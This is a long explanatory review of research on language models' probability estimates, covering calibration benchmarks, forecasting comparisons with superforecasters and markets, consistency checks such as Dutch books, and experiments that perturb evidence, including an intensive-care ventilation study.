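Tests that use short questions may make models look better calibrated than they are. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then spent up to three weeks working on them. The researchers excluded conjectures that had already been settled or had faulty statements, which left 87. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled nine of the 87, or 10.3%.

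The model was much better at ranking the conjectures than at assigning them probabilities. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use these ratings to decide what to try first. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of the problem for a full proof.

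The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. A model that thought only ten conjectures met the 50% minimum could not have listed 100, so the request may have inflated its estimates. The minimum also ruled out a good Brier score. With a success rate of 10.3%, the best score from a constant estimate of at least 50% is 0.25, compared with 0.092 for stating the base rate. The model scored 0.351, which is worse than 0.25, so it was overconfident even after allowing for the minimum.

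### Zero calibration error from an uninformative number

Calibration error alone would not have shown the useful ranking in that study. It can also be zero when the stated probabilities carry no information, as with the forecaster who always says 50%. Suppose two models give identical answers to 100 questions, with 48 of the 50 easy ones and 28 of the 50 hard ones right, for an accuracy of 76%. One always states 76% and has zero calibration error. The other states 90% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, so its probabilities help identify which answers are more likely to be right, but its calibration error is 5 percentage points.

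| Confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 76% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.182 |
| 90% easy, 60% hard | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.145 |

The flat model has the lower calibration error. But if a company sends every answer with confidence below 70% to a human, it will send none of the flat model's answers. It will send the other model's answers to the 50 hard questions, which include 22 of that model's 24 mistakes. The flat model's calibration error of zero also depends on the mix of questions. If users ask only hard ones, its error rises to 20 percentage points, while the other model's is 4.

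Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small reasoning models gave confidence below 50% on fewer than 5% of their responses. They then trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that penalized miscalibration. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not rise. The trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

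### Forecasts of events

For forecasts, the most detailed calibration figures come from Prophet Arena, a live benchmark built on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Traders there buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested 23 models on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. Every model received the same news, gathered by a search program, and the current market prices. These are the results for the five models that they highlight:

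| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

The Brier scores of GPT-5 and the market are too close to separate. Matching the market is limited evidence of skill, because a model could do it by copying the price. But copying would have produced the market's calibration error of 0.069, and the better models had lower errors, so they must have adjusted the prices in a useful way. Across all 23 models, strong ones had errors of 0.05 or less and weaker ones between 0.06 and 0.2. Much of the gap between the best and worst came from forecasts below 10% and above 90%, which were common.

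About three quarters of the events were in sports, and the models are now more than a year old. Some models beat the market when the outcome was still far off, but the market did better closer to the outcome because traders reacted faster to news.

Models do considerably worse without news or prices. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the question for each of 3,000 events from Polymarket, another prediction market. On events that resolved from June 30, 2025 onwards, the Brier scores were 0.183 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.186 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.189 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.192 for Opus 4.6. These models did only a little better than always stating the base rate, which would have scored about 0.216.

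Surprisingly, the older Opus 4.1 did slightly better here than Opus 4.6, by a statistically significant 0.009. On Confidence Bench, Opus 4.6 tied for first and Opus 4.1 was in the bottom five. Opus 4.6 even had an advantage here, because its training data ran to August 2025 and may have included some of the outcomes. Whatever improved Opus 4.6's confidence in its own answers evidently did not improve its forecasts.

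Models can also differ more in calibration than in accuracy. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four leading models, working as agents, on the tournament's 104 matches. They made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply. Calibration errors can also be larger than those in Prophet Arena. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which used 265 questions, a small model trained to forecast had the lowest calibration error, 0.128, and the leading general models did worse. Chance probably accounts for part of these errors because there were so few questions.

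### How the forecasts compare with people's

Most tests of AI systems against expert human forecasters use overall scores, which combine calibration and discrimination. The best AI systems now score about as well as the experts.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. In spring 2026, the superforecasters had still led the best AI system on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't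 Measure (Yet)*.

The human baseline in this comparison is weak. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so their performance on newer questions has to be estimated by adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to relying on these old forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time. The adjustment may have a large effect. In August 2026, *The copier line* calculated the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions as 0.060, based on 57 resolved questions. If that is on the same scale as Good Judgment's 0.039, their score got much worse even though they made no new forecasts.

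Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by having experts and AI systems answer the same new questions. Its score is zero if the two teams did equally well and negative if the experts won. The ten best bots, pooled into a team, scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, Metaculus measured −1.25 on 99 questions (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, which is not meaningfully different from zero. Individual experts still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together.

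These results are for whole systems, which typically search for news and combine several forecasts. A chatbot asked a plain question will do worse. In the spring, Metaculus gave many models the same prompt and a news summary, and only GPT-5.1 reached the top 20 in the bot tournament. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialized systems. He also reports that, about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a market crash would change if a given party won an election. Those questions are closer to asking how a probability should respond to evidence.

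### Training on human preferences

One common explanation for miscalibration is that models are calibrated after pretraining and become less so in later training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by minimizing its error on each token, as measured by the logarithmic score. Because this score is strictly proper, the model does best by giving each continuation its true frequency. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that miscalibration should therefore be small at this stage.

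Training on human preferences has a different optimum from training on the logarithmic score. Suppose that 60% of texts would continue a question with answer A and 40% with answer B, and that people prefer replies that say A. The logarithmic score is best when the model gives A a probability of 60%, but the expected reward is highest when it gives A 100% and so always writes A. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from its pretrained version, which reduces the shift toward A but doesn't eliminate it.

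The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's points lay close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram, and after post-training they were clearly off it. The plots cover only the token probabilities of answer letters in one old model, and they don't show which part of post-training worsened calibration. Tian and colleagues found soon afterwards that chat models could state fairly well-calibrated numbers when asked. People who still cite the plots as proof that human feedback ruins calibration are therefore overstating the evidence.

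### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues put more weight on how developers grade models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the authors and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses can only gain. The proposed alternative subtracts points for wrong answers. The table shows the expected score from answering, while "I don't know" always scores zero:

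| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point if wrong | Lose 3 points if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses λ points, an answer with a chance p of being right scores p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p is greater than λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for three. Without a penalty, answering raises the expected score however unlikely the answer is to be right.

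The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it only explains why a model guesses, not why it calls a guess 95% certain. A model could answer every question, honestly add "30% confident" and still get full marks for its correct answers on an ordinary benchmark. Such grading ignores the stated number, so it does not reward accurate confidence. Explaining overconfidence requires a further step, such as a model learning to write its guesses in the same assured style as its knowledge. That is plausible, but only experiments can show whether it happens.

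Some experiments support parts of the argument. *KARL* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for right answers made it more accurate but also made it stop declining to answer. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small Gemma 4 model trained on correctness alone seems to have become more overconfident, which is closer to the argument's missing step.

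The original work does not test the claim about training. Vempala, one of its authors, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Recent models' results also count against a strong version of the claim. Benchmarks that reward guessing were still the norm in 2025 and 2026, yet the Brier scores of successive Claude Opus models on Confidence Bench fell from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103. Penalizing errors is not a simple fix either. *KARL* found that a model that is usually wrong early in training can learn to decline everything and never recover, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives a similar collapse mathematically.

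### Where the numbers are too low

Neither explanation predicts underconfidence, which is also common. On Confidence Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident about the unknowable facts. On those questions, the stronger models mostly gave 25% as their confidence but were right far more often than that, perhaps because the true answer was often the most ordinary of the four options.

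ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider this preferable to overconfidence in most uses. For a model's own answers, that is often right, since the usual cost is an unnecessary check by a human. It doesn't carry over to claims about the world. On EDB-Bio, where leading models gave biological hypotheses probabilities that were too low, a low number is not a cautious one. A model that gives a true hypothesis 10% is stating 90% confidence that it is false, and a laboratory that trusted the number might never run the experiment.

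## Do the numbers stay the same when nothing relevant has changed?

Suppose a model gives a hypothesis a probability of 50%, reads a new laboratory result, and then answers 55%. The result may have caused the increase, but the model might also have answered 55% if asked again without it. An experimenter can attribute a shift to the evidence only after measuring how much the answers vary when no evidence is added.

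Even modest noise can hide the effect of weak evidence. If a model's answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between one answer before the evidence and one after it has a standard deviation of about 7 points, even if the evidence is worthless. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should raise a 50% estimate to only 54.5%. Averaging ten answers before and ten after reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 2.2 points, about half the expected shift. The same evidence should raise a 90% estimate by just 1.5 points, so detecting that shift equally clearly would take about 90 answers before and 90 after.

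Averaging repeated answers removes only the randomness of sampling. A model's answer can also depend on the wording of the question, and it can contradict the model's answers to closely related questions. Repeating the same prompt won't reveal either problem. A useful control is to add text that should make no difference and measure how far the answer moves. Zeng and Zhang's intensive-care study includes neutral and redundant evidence, which can serve as this control.

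### Asking the same question again

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a chatbot picks its tokens. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the most probable token and so give the same answer every time. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) note in *Fake Date Tests* that in practice it often doesn't, because of how the software runs. A temperature of zero also mostly hides the instability instead of removing it. If 70% and 75% are almost equally probable answers, the model will write the same one each time, but a trivial change to the prompt may make it write the other.

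Eliseev and Seleznev use a better design. They ask models to forecast economic figures, such as the US Federal Reserve's interest rate a year ahead, from a few statistics in the prompt, and tell them to use no other knowledge from after a cutoff date. They change only the supposed date of the forecast, from a real date in the past to one well after the model's release. If the model followed the instruction, this change would make no difference. They sample many forecasts for each version and compare the two distributions, to separate any effect of the date from sampling noise. The distributions differed for every model they tested. These were forecasts of economic values, but the same comparison works for probabilities.

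### Changing the wording

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared ten ways of obtaining a model's confidence in its own answers. They used 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and four sets of factual questions. They propose three measures, none of which requires knowing the right answers:

- **Robustness** is about the prompt. They word the instruction to answer in ten ways, such as "Answer the question with minimal words", and keep the cases where the model's answer means the same thing. Robustness is one minus the average standard deviation of the confidence, so 0.99 means a typical spread of one point.
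- **Stability** is the same calculation for answers that mean the same thing, among ten sampled from a single prompt.
- **Sensitivity** is about answers that mean different things. It measures how much more the confidence differs between the most common answer and the least common one than it differs among versions of the most common answer.

These are the averages for five of the methods on trivia questions, with the AUROC for comparison:

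| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

A model that always stated 95% confidence would score a perfect 1 in both of the first two columns. Something like this probably explains much of stated confidence's excellent scores there, since its calibration error on these questions was 0.37. Xia and colleagues illustrate the general point with a simulated estimator that uses the exact difficulty of each question but ignores the answer it is supposed to judge. It gets a calibration error of 0.01, an AUROC of 0.83 and perfect stability, but its sensitivity is zero.

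Low sensitivity can be appropriate, because two different wrong answers may deserve the same low confidence. But Xia and colleagues also looked separately at the cases where one answer was right and the other wrong. For P(True), average sensitivity was 0.35 in those cases and 0.23 in the rest. For stated confidence, the averages were 0.089 and 0.084, so it was almost equally sensitive whether or not the change of answer affected correctness.

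The robustness figure for stated confidence also comes from a mild test, in which only the instruction to answer changed. When Xia and colleagues reworded the request for confidence instead, robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, so the typical spread rose from 1.4 points to 8.7. Their seven versions used scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 100% and 0 to 10, replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", or offered a list of phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain". Part of the spread comes from converting phrases to numbers. For example, "Almost Certain" counts as 95%, so a model that states 100% on a numerical scale can't give the same answer with a phrase. Still, 8.7 points is nearly twice the shift that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 justifies at 50%. An experiment on evidence should therefore word the request for confidence the same way before and after the evidence changes.

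Larger models did somewhat better on all three measures, but the trend varied between methods and model families. For stated confidence, robustness and stability generally improved with size, but sensitivity showed no clear pattern. Larger models also gave steadier ratings when the request for confidence changed. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had more trouble, especially when they had to choose a phrase from a lettered list.

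Large models can still be inconsistent, though. Mistral Large has 123 billion parameters, more than any other model in the study whose size is public. On a trivia question about the element with the symbol Ti, it gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but stated 100% confidence under five of them and 0% under the other five. This example is extreme, but averages over thousands of questions can hide others like it. All of the models in the study are well behind the current best.

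### Changing the labels on the data

Evidence often reaches a model as a set of measurements with arbitrary labels and layout. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) tested whether these details affect a model's predictions. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, examples each with ten numbers and an outcome. The outcome was a weighted sum of the numbers plus a little noise, and the model had to predict the outcome for 1,000 new cases.

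In the worst case, with ten examples, changing variable names like "X0" to names like "First_Variable" changed the average error by 82%. With numbers drawn from a different distribution, the same renaming changed it by 26%, and reversing the order of the ten examples changed it by 34%. The temperature was zero, and Liu and colleagues concluded from a second run that randomness could not explain the differences. Training the model on 4,000 examples reduced the effect of renaming to about 2%. But the trained model's error still changed by as much as 24% when the data came in JSON, a common data format, instead of sentences.

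These outputs were predictions of a quantity, so the percentages are not direct evidence about probabilities. The measure could also understate the problem, because individual predictions can change a lot while the average error stays the same. The study is at least a reason to keep labels, order and format fixed when testing how a model responds to data.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Related questions allow a stricter test, because the rules of probability limit which combinations of answers are consistent. Philosophers and statisticians often explain these limits with bets. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 60%, it should be willing to pay up to 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens. Suppose it gives one team a 60% chance of winning a final and the other team 50%. It would then be willing to pay $1.10 for the two contracts, but would get back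 only $1 whichever team wins. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists if and only if a forecaster's probabilities break the basic rules.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, which has no reasoning mode. They adapted questions from ForecastBench to test three rules, with ten scenarios for each. Gemini gave these answers when each question came in a separate conversation:

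| Rule | One question | A related question |
|---|---|---|
| Two descriptions of an event get the same probability | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China does not: 88% |
| A stricter condition is never more likely | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | Russia controls at least 75%: 80% |

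A trader could exploit Gemini's answers about Donbass by buying the 70% contract from it for 60 cents and selling it the 75% contract for 80 cents. The trader would keep the 20-cent difference. If Russia controls at least 75%, the trader owes a dollar on the 75% contract but collects a dollar on the 70% contract.

Across separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. This overstates the models' inconsistency, because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, and sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7. Suppose a model has perfectly consistent estimates, but each answer is equally likely to come out 5 points low, exactly right or 5 points high. Its answers about an event and its opposite would add up to 100% only a third of the time, so noise alone would produce a violation rate of 67%.

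Some of the pairs are also imperfect. In one, the first question is whether Elon Musk will be removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027, and the second is whether he will still hold the job on January 1, 2027. Musk could also resign, so the two probabilities could correctly add up to less than 100%. Neither problem explains a total of 123% for Taiwan, but a total of 101% counts the same in the violation rate.

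### Within one conversation

The same models broke the rules much less often when the related questions were asked in a single conversation, with the earlier answers visible. Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma broke a rule in one of its 30 scenarios. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no set of beliefs that carries over between conversations. They rely on this result in their tests of posterior accuracy, where the model gets all its information in one conversation.

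Their conclusion is plausible, but a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% can pass this test by subtracting it from 100 to answer the opposite question. The two answers will then be consistent even if the model would have started with 15% in another conversation. In tests of how models respond to evidence, asking for the probabilities before and after the evidence in one conversation reduces noise, but the model may adjust its second answer to fit the first. Separate conversations avoid this but need more repetitions.

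### How large is a contradiction?

A graded measure deals better with noise than a count of violations. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, introduced one based on arbitrage, which means making a guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices. They treat the model's probabilities as prices in a market that pays traders according to the logarithmic score, and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. If the model gives an event a probability p and its opposite a probability q, this is

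−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The profit is zero when p and q add up to 1. It is about 0.0001 for answers of 50% and 51%, and about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, so making the contradiction ten times as large makes the profit about a hundred times as large. Answers of 89% and 1% also have a sum ten points away from 100%, but the profit is 0.057, because a ten-point error is a larger error in odds near 0% or 100%.

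Paleka and colleagues counted a violation only if the profit was at least 0.01, to allow for noise. Even so, o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed on 52% to 58% of pairs of opposites and paraphrases, depending on the set of questions. Another of their ten checks tests whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, equals the probability of both. Forecasters that did better on this check tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For pairs of opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so that check was a poor guide to accuracy.

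Consistency can't replace accuracy, since a forecaster that always says 50% gives consistent answers to a question, its opposite and its paraphrases. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove particular kinds of contradiction. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks they had targeted, but it didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or accuracy.

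### Why Prophet Arena's verdict is more favorable

Yang and colleagues tested models' robustness and logical consistency on 100 events from Prophet Arena and judged both "largely mature" for most models. Their tests measured different things from those behind the other findings, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

Yang and colleagues tested robustness by asking whether a model's calibration stays stable when the prompt or the method of obtaining probabilities changes. But calibration can stay the same while individual forecasts change a lot. Suppose a model forecasts 40 events, giving 20 of them an 80% chance and the other 20 a 60% chance. When the prompt is reworded, ten forecasts fall from 80% to 60% and ten rise from 60% to 80%. If seven events happen in each of those groups of ten, along with nine of the ten that stay at 80% and five of the ten that stay at 60%, the model is perfectly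 calibrated under both wordings, even though half of its forecasts moved by 20 points.

To test consistency, they asked whether models understand how an event's markets are related, such as when only one team can win a championship. A model forecasts all of an event's markets from the same news and prices, and the prices are already roughly consistent because traders can profit from inconsistencies. This setup is much closer to Filbry's single conversation than to separate ones, and models did well in both settings.

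Prophet Arena's result is somewhat reassuring for anyone who needs a batch of forecasts to be reliable on average. It is less reassuring for tests of how forecasts respond to evidence, because those tests compare individual forecasts and often collect them in separate conversations.

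## Do the numbers respond to small changes in evidence?

An experimenter can test how a model responds to a small change in evidence with an evidence perturbation, which means writing two prompts that differ only in one piece of evidence and comparing the probabilities the model states. Ordinary forecasting records are much less informative, because several things usually change at once and nobody can tell which one moved the estimate.

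### How to perturb evidence

Suppose a model is asked for the probability that a hospital patient will need a ventilator within a day. The experimenter changes only the patient's breathing rate and keeps the rest of the record fixed, including its wording, order and format. A good experiment both raises and lowers the rate, because a model that raised its estimate after any new measurement would otherwise look responsive to the evidence. It also uses changes of several sizes and a control in which the new text carries no information about the outcome. The model answers each version many times, in separate conversations, so that random variation or the influence of an earlier answer isn't mistaken for an effect of the evidence.

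The estimate should move in the right direction, move further when the evidence is stronger, and stay put when the text is neutral. Here is how four invented models might do, with changes in percentage points:

| Model | Weak evidence for | Strong evidence for | Weak evidence against | Strong evidence against | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | +3 | +10 | −3 | −10 | 0 |
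| Rises after any new text | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Responds to direction only | +8 | +8 | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Overreacts threefold | +9 | +30 | −9 | −30 | 0 |

The model in the bottom row passes all three tests, even though each of its updates is three times as large as it should be. To judge whether an update is the right size, an experimenter needs to know the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is rarely known for real evidence.

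### Small changes in a patient's breathing

Zeng and Zhang ran an experiment of this kind on intensive-care records. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, estimated the risk that a patient would need invasive ventilation (a machine breathing for them through a tube) within 24 hours. Each case covered two consecutive points in a patient's stay. The prompt included the patient's earlier state, the model's earlier estimate and new breathing measurements. Only the new measurements differed between versions of the prompt.

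In the worsening versions, the patient breathed faster, had less oxygen in the blood and needed a higher flow of supplemental oxygen. The improving versions changed all three in the opposite direction. Each of the 4,545 steps had six such versions and two controls, so the model gave 36,360 answers.

| Evidence | Breaths per minute | Blood oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow | Average change, worsening | Average change, improving |
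|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 points | 1 L/min | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 points | 2 L/min | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | 14 | 7 points | 4 L/min | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

The model's estimate usually moved in the right direction. It rose in 97.3% to 99.9% of the worsening cases, depending on the strength of the evidence, and fell in 86.8% to 91.9% of the improving ones. As the evidence got stronger, the change in the estimate stayed the same or grew, as it should, in 99.9% of steps for worsening cases and 97.6% for improving ones.

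The control results look equally good, but the controls were easy to pass. When told there were no new measurements, the model did not change its estimate. When given the old measurements again, it changed its estimate by 0.7 points on average and kept it exactly the same in 97% of cases. The model could pass by copying a number, because the prompt included its earlier estimate with instructions to keep or revise it. The model also ran with random sampling switched off. A new measurement unrelated to breathing would have been a harder test.

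The model passed these tests but forecast poorly. On the unaltered records, without its earlier estimates, its AUROC was only 0.545 and its Brier score was 0.281, worse than always answering 50%. Zeng and Zhang ran this perturbation only on Qwen3-8B, so the results may not hold for larger or newer models.

### Why worsening moved the estimate more

Worsening evidence moved the estimate further than improving evidence, by 4.8 points for subtle changes, 12.1 for moderate ones and 19.7 for strong ones. Some of this difference could come from the scale, since an estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each rise by the most the estimate could have risen, and each fall by the most it could have fallen. After this adjustment, the model still responded more to worsening evidence for moderate changes (a difference of 0.06) and strong ones (0.16),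 but slightly more to improving evidence for subtle ones (0.03).

Bayes' rule doesn't imply equal shares of the available room, however. Take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 in one direction or the other:

| Prior | After evidence for | Share of room above used | After evidence against | Share of room below used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.8% | 0.23 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.60 | 20% | 0.60 |
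| 90% | 97.3% | 0.73 | 69.2% | 0.23 |

A forecaster that treats good and bad news as equally strong evidence appears to respond far more to the good news when its estimate is 10%, and far more to the bad news when its estimate is 90%. Yet with strong evidence, Zeng and Zhang found the largest tilt towards worsening (0.32) in the lowest of four bands of earlier estimates, where equal weights would have produced a tilt towards improvement. In the highest band the tilt was 0.07, which may be less than equal weights would produce. So the model probably gave more weight to worsening when its estimate was low, but the adjusted average is a poor measure of how much more.

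It may also have been right to do so. For a patient who takes 18 breaths a minute, has an oxygen saturation of 96% and gets no supplemental oxygen, strong worsening means 32 breaths, 89% and four litres a minute, which is alarming. An equal change in the other direction would mean 4 breaths, 103% and minus four litres, which is impossible. Zeng and Zhang capped the changes at physiological limits, so for patients near normal the improving version contained a smaller change than the worsening one. Becoming slightly healthier than normal is also weak evidence of whether someone will need a ventilator.

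### One added sentence

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models with evidence in everyday language. Each item has a photo caption, a hypothesis about the scene, and two sentences from an existing dataset, one that should make the hypothesis more likely and one that should make it less likely. An invented example is the caption "A man with wet hair leaves a building", the hypothesis that he has been swimming, and the sentences "The building smells of chlorine" and "It is raining hard". In separate conversations, the model gives the hypothesis a probability with neither sentence and with each sentence alone, introduced by the words "Here is something else you learned".

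Jhang measures movement by averaging the rise after the supporting sentence and the fall after the opposing one. The starting probability cancels out, so the movement is half the gap between the two later answers. For example, answers of 70% and 30% give a movement of 20 percentage points.

Jhang tested 15 configurations (a model plus a way of running it) on 120 or 240 items each. For all 15, answers moved in the right direction on average, by between 16.1 points for Xing4.0-29B and 28.9 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The table shows seven of the configurations. "Reversals" are answers that moved the wrong way, and "extreme answers" are those of 5% or lower, or 95% or higher.

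| Configuration | Movement | Reversals, "you learned" → "someone said" | Extreme answers, one estimate → five | Change in movement with five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 28.3 | 5.0% → 7.9% | 32.3% → 23.3% | −3.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 26.6 | 6.2% → 9.2% | 38.8% → 22.5% | −2.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 9.2% → 11.7% | 25.2% → 14.4% | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 7.9% → 12.5% | 24.0% → 17.5% | +0.5 |
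| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 16.3% → 22.1% | 42.0% → 4.9% | −13.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 14.6% → 17.3% | 29.6% → 4.3% | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.3% → 19.2% | 14.4% → 4.2% | −2.3 |

Individual answers were less reliable than these averages. GPT-6.1 Sol moved its estimate in the right direction for 83% of the sentences, Qwen3-8B for 66% and OLMo-2-7B for 55%. For Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the two small models that Jhang ran locally, 16% to 29% of the sentences left the estimate unchanged, depending on the model and the type of sentence. For the other five configurations in the table, the range was 7% to 15%. Jhang suggests that the answers before and after often fall on the same round number. A model that starts at 100% also can't go any higher when it reads a supporting sentence.

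Some of the reversals probably come from noise or faulty labels rather than mistakes about the evidence. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 77% of them were movements of ten points or less, which could easily be noise. The people who checked the original dataset also thought that about 9% of the sentences meant to weaken a hypothesis actually strengthened it.

The Qwen3-8B result is surprising because the same model's estimates moved in the right direction in 87% to nearly 100% of cases in the intensive-care experiment. Differences in design probably explain much of the gap. In the intensive-care experiment, the model could see its earlier estimate, random sampling was turned off, and three measurements all implied a change in the same direction. In Jhang's experiment, the model had to produce both estimates independently, with random sampling, from sentences that take some interpretation.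 A score for "moving in the right direction" therefore depends heavily on how noisy the procedure is, and scores from different designs aren't comparable.

Jhang's items test only the direction in which estimates move, because they are not graded by strength and none of the added sentences is neutral. They also come without correct probabilities, and Jhang does not claim that a movement of 16 or 29 points is too large or too small.

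### From "you learned" to "someone said"

In another test, Jhang introduced each sentence with "Someone said that" instead. An anonymous claim may be false, so it should normally move the estimate in the same direction but by less. The movement shrank by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations, and the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, showed no clear difference. In the seven configurations in the table, the new wording still produced about 75% to 95% of the original movement, so the models treated an anonymous claim almost like a fact.

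Reversals also became more common in all seven. Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of some updates and doesn't just shrink them. One possible reason is that models have learned that people often say "someone said" when they doubt a claim. Another is that models start reasoning about the conversation instead of the scene.

Noise could produce the same pattern, though. If single answers have a standard deviation of 5 points and adding a sentence raises the average estimate by 10 points, about 8% of before-and-after comparisons will show a fall by chance. If hearsay cuts that average rise to 7.5 points, the share grows to 14%, even though the evidence still supports a higher estimate.

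Some individual changes are too large for this explanation. One caption describes two college football players in a game, and the opposing sentence is that the players are all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B's estimate fell from 80% to 0% when the sentence was presented as something it had learned, but rose to 100% when it was presented as something someone said. Ignoring an absurd rumor would be sensible, but it should have left the estimate near 80%.

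*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tests how models respond to a change in a source's reliability. Two sources disagree about a fact, and the experiment swaps their track records while keeping everything else the same. Several of the 13 models, including the four named here, identified the more reliable source at least 98% of the time when asked in a separate conversation. But the swap changed how often GPT-6 Sol sided with a given source by 100 percentage points, compared with 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and 0 for Qwen3.8-27B.

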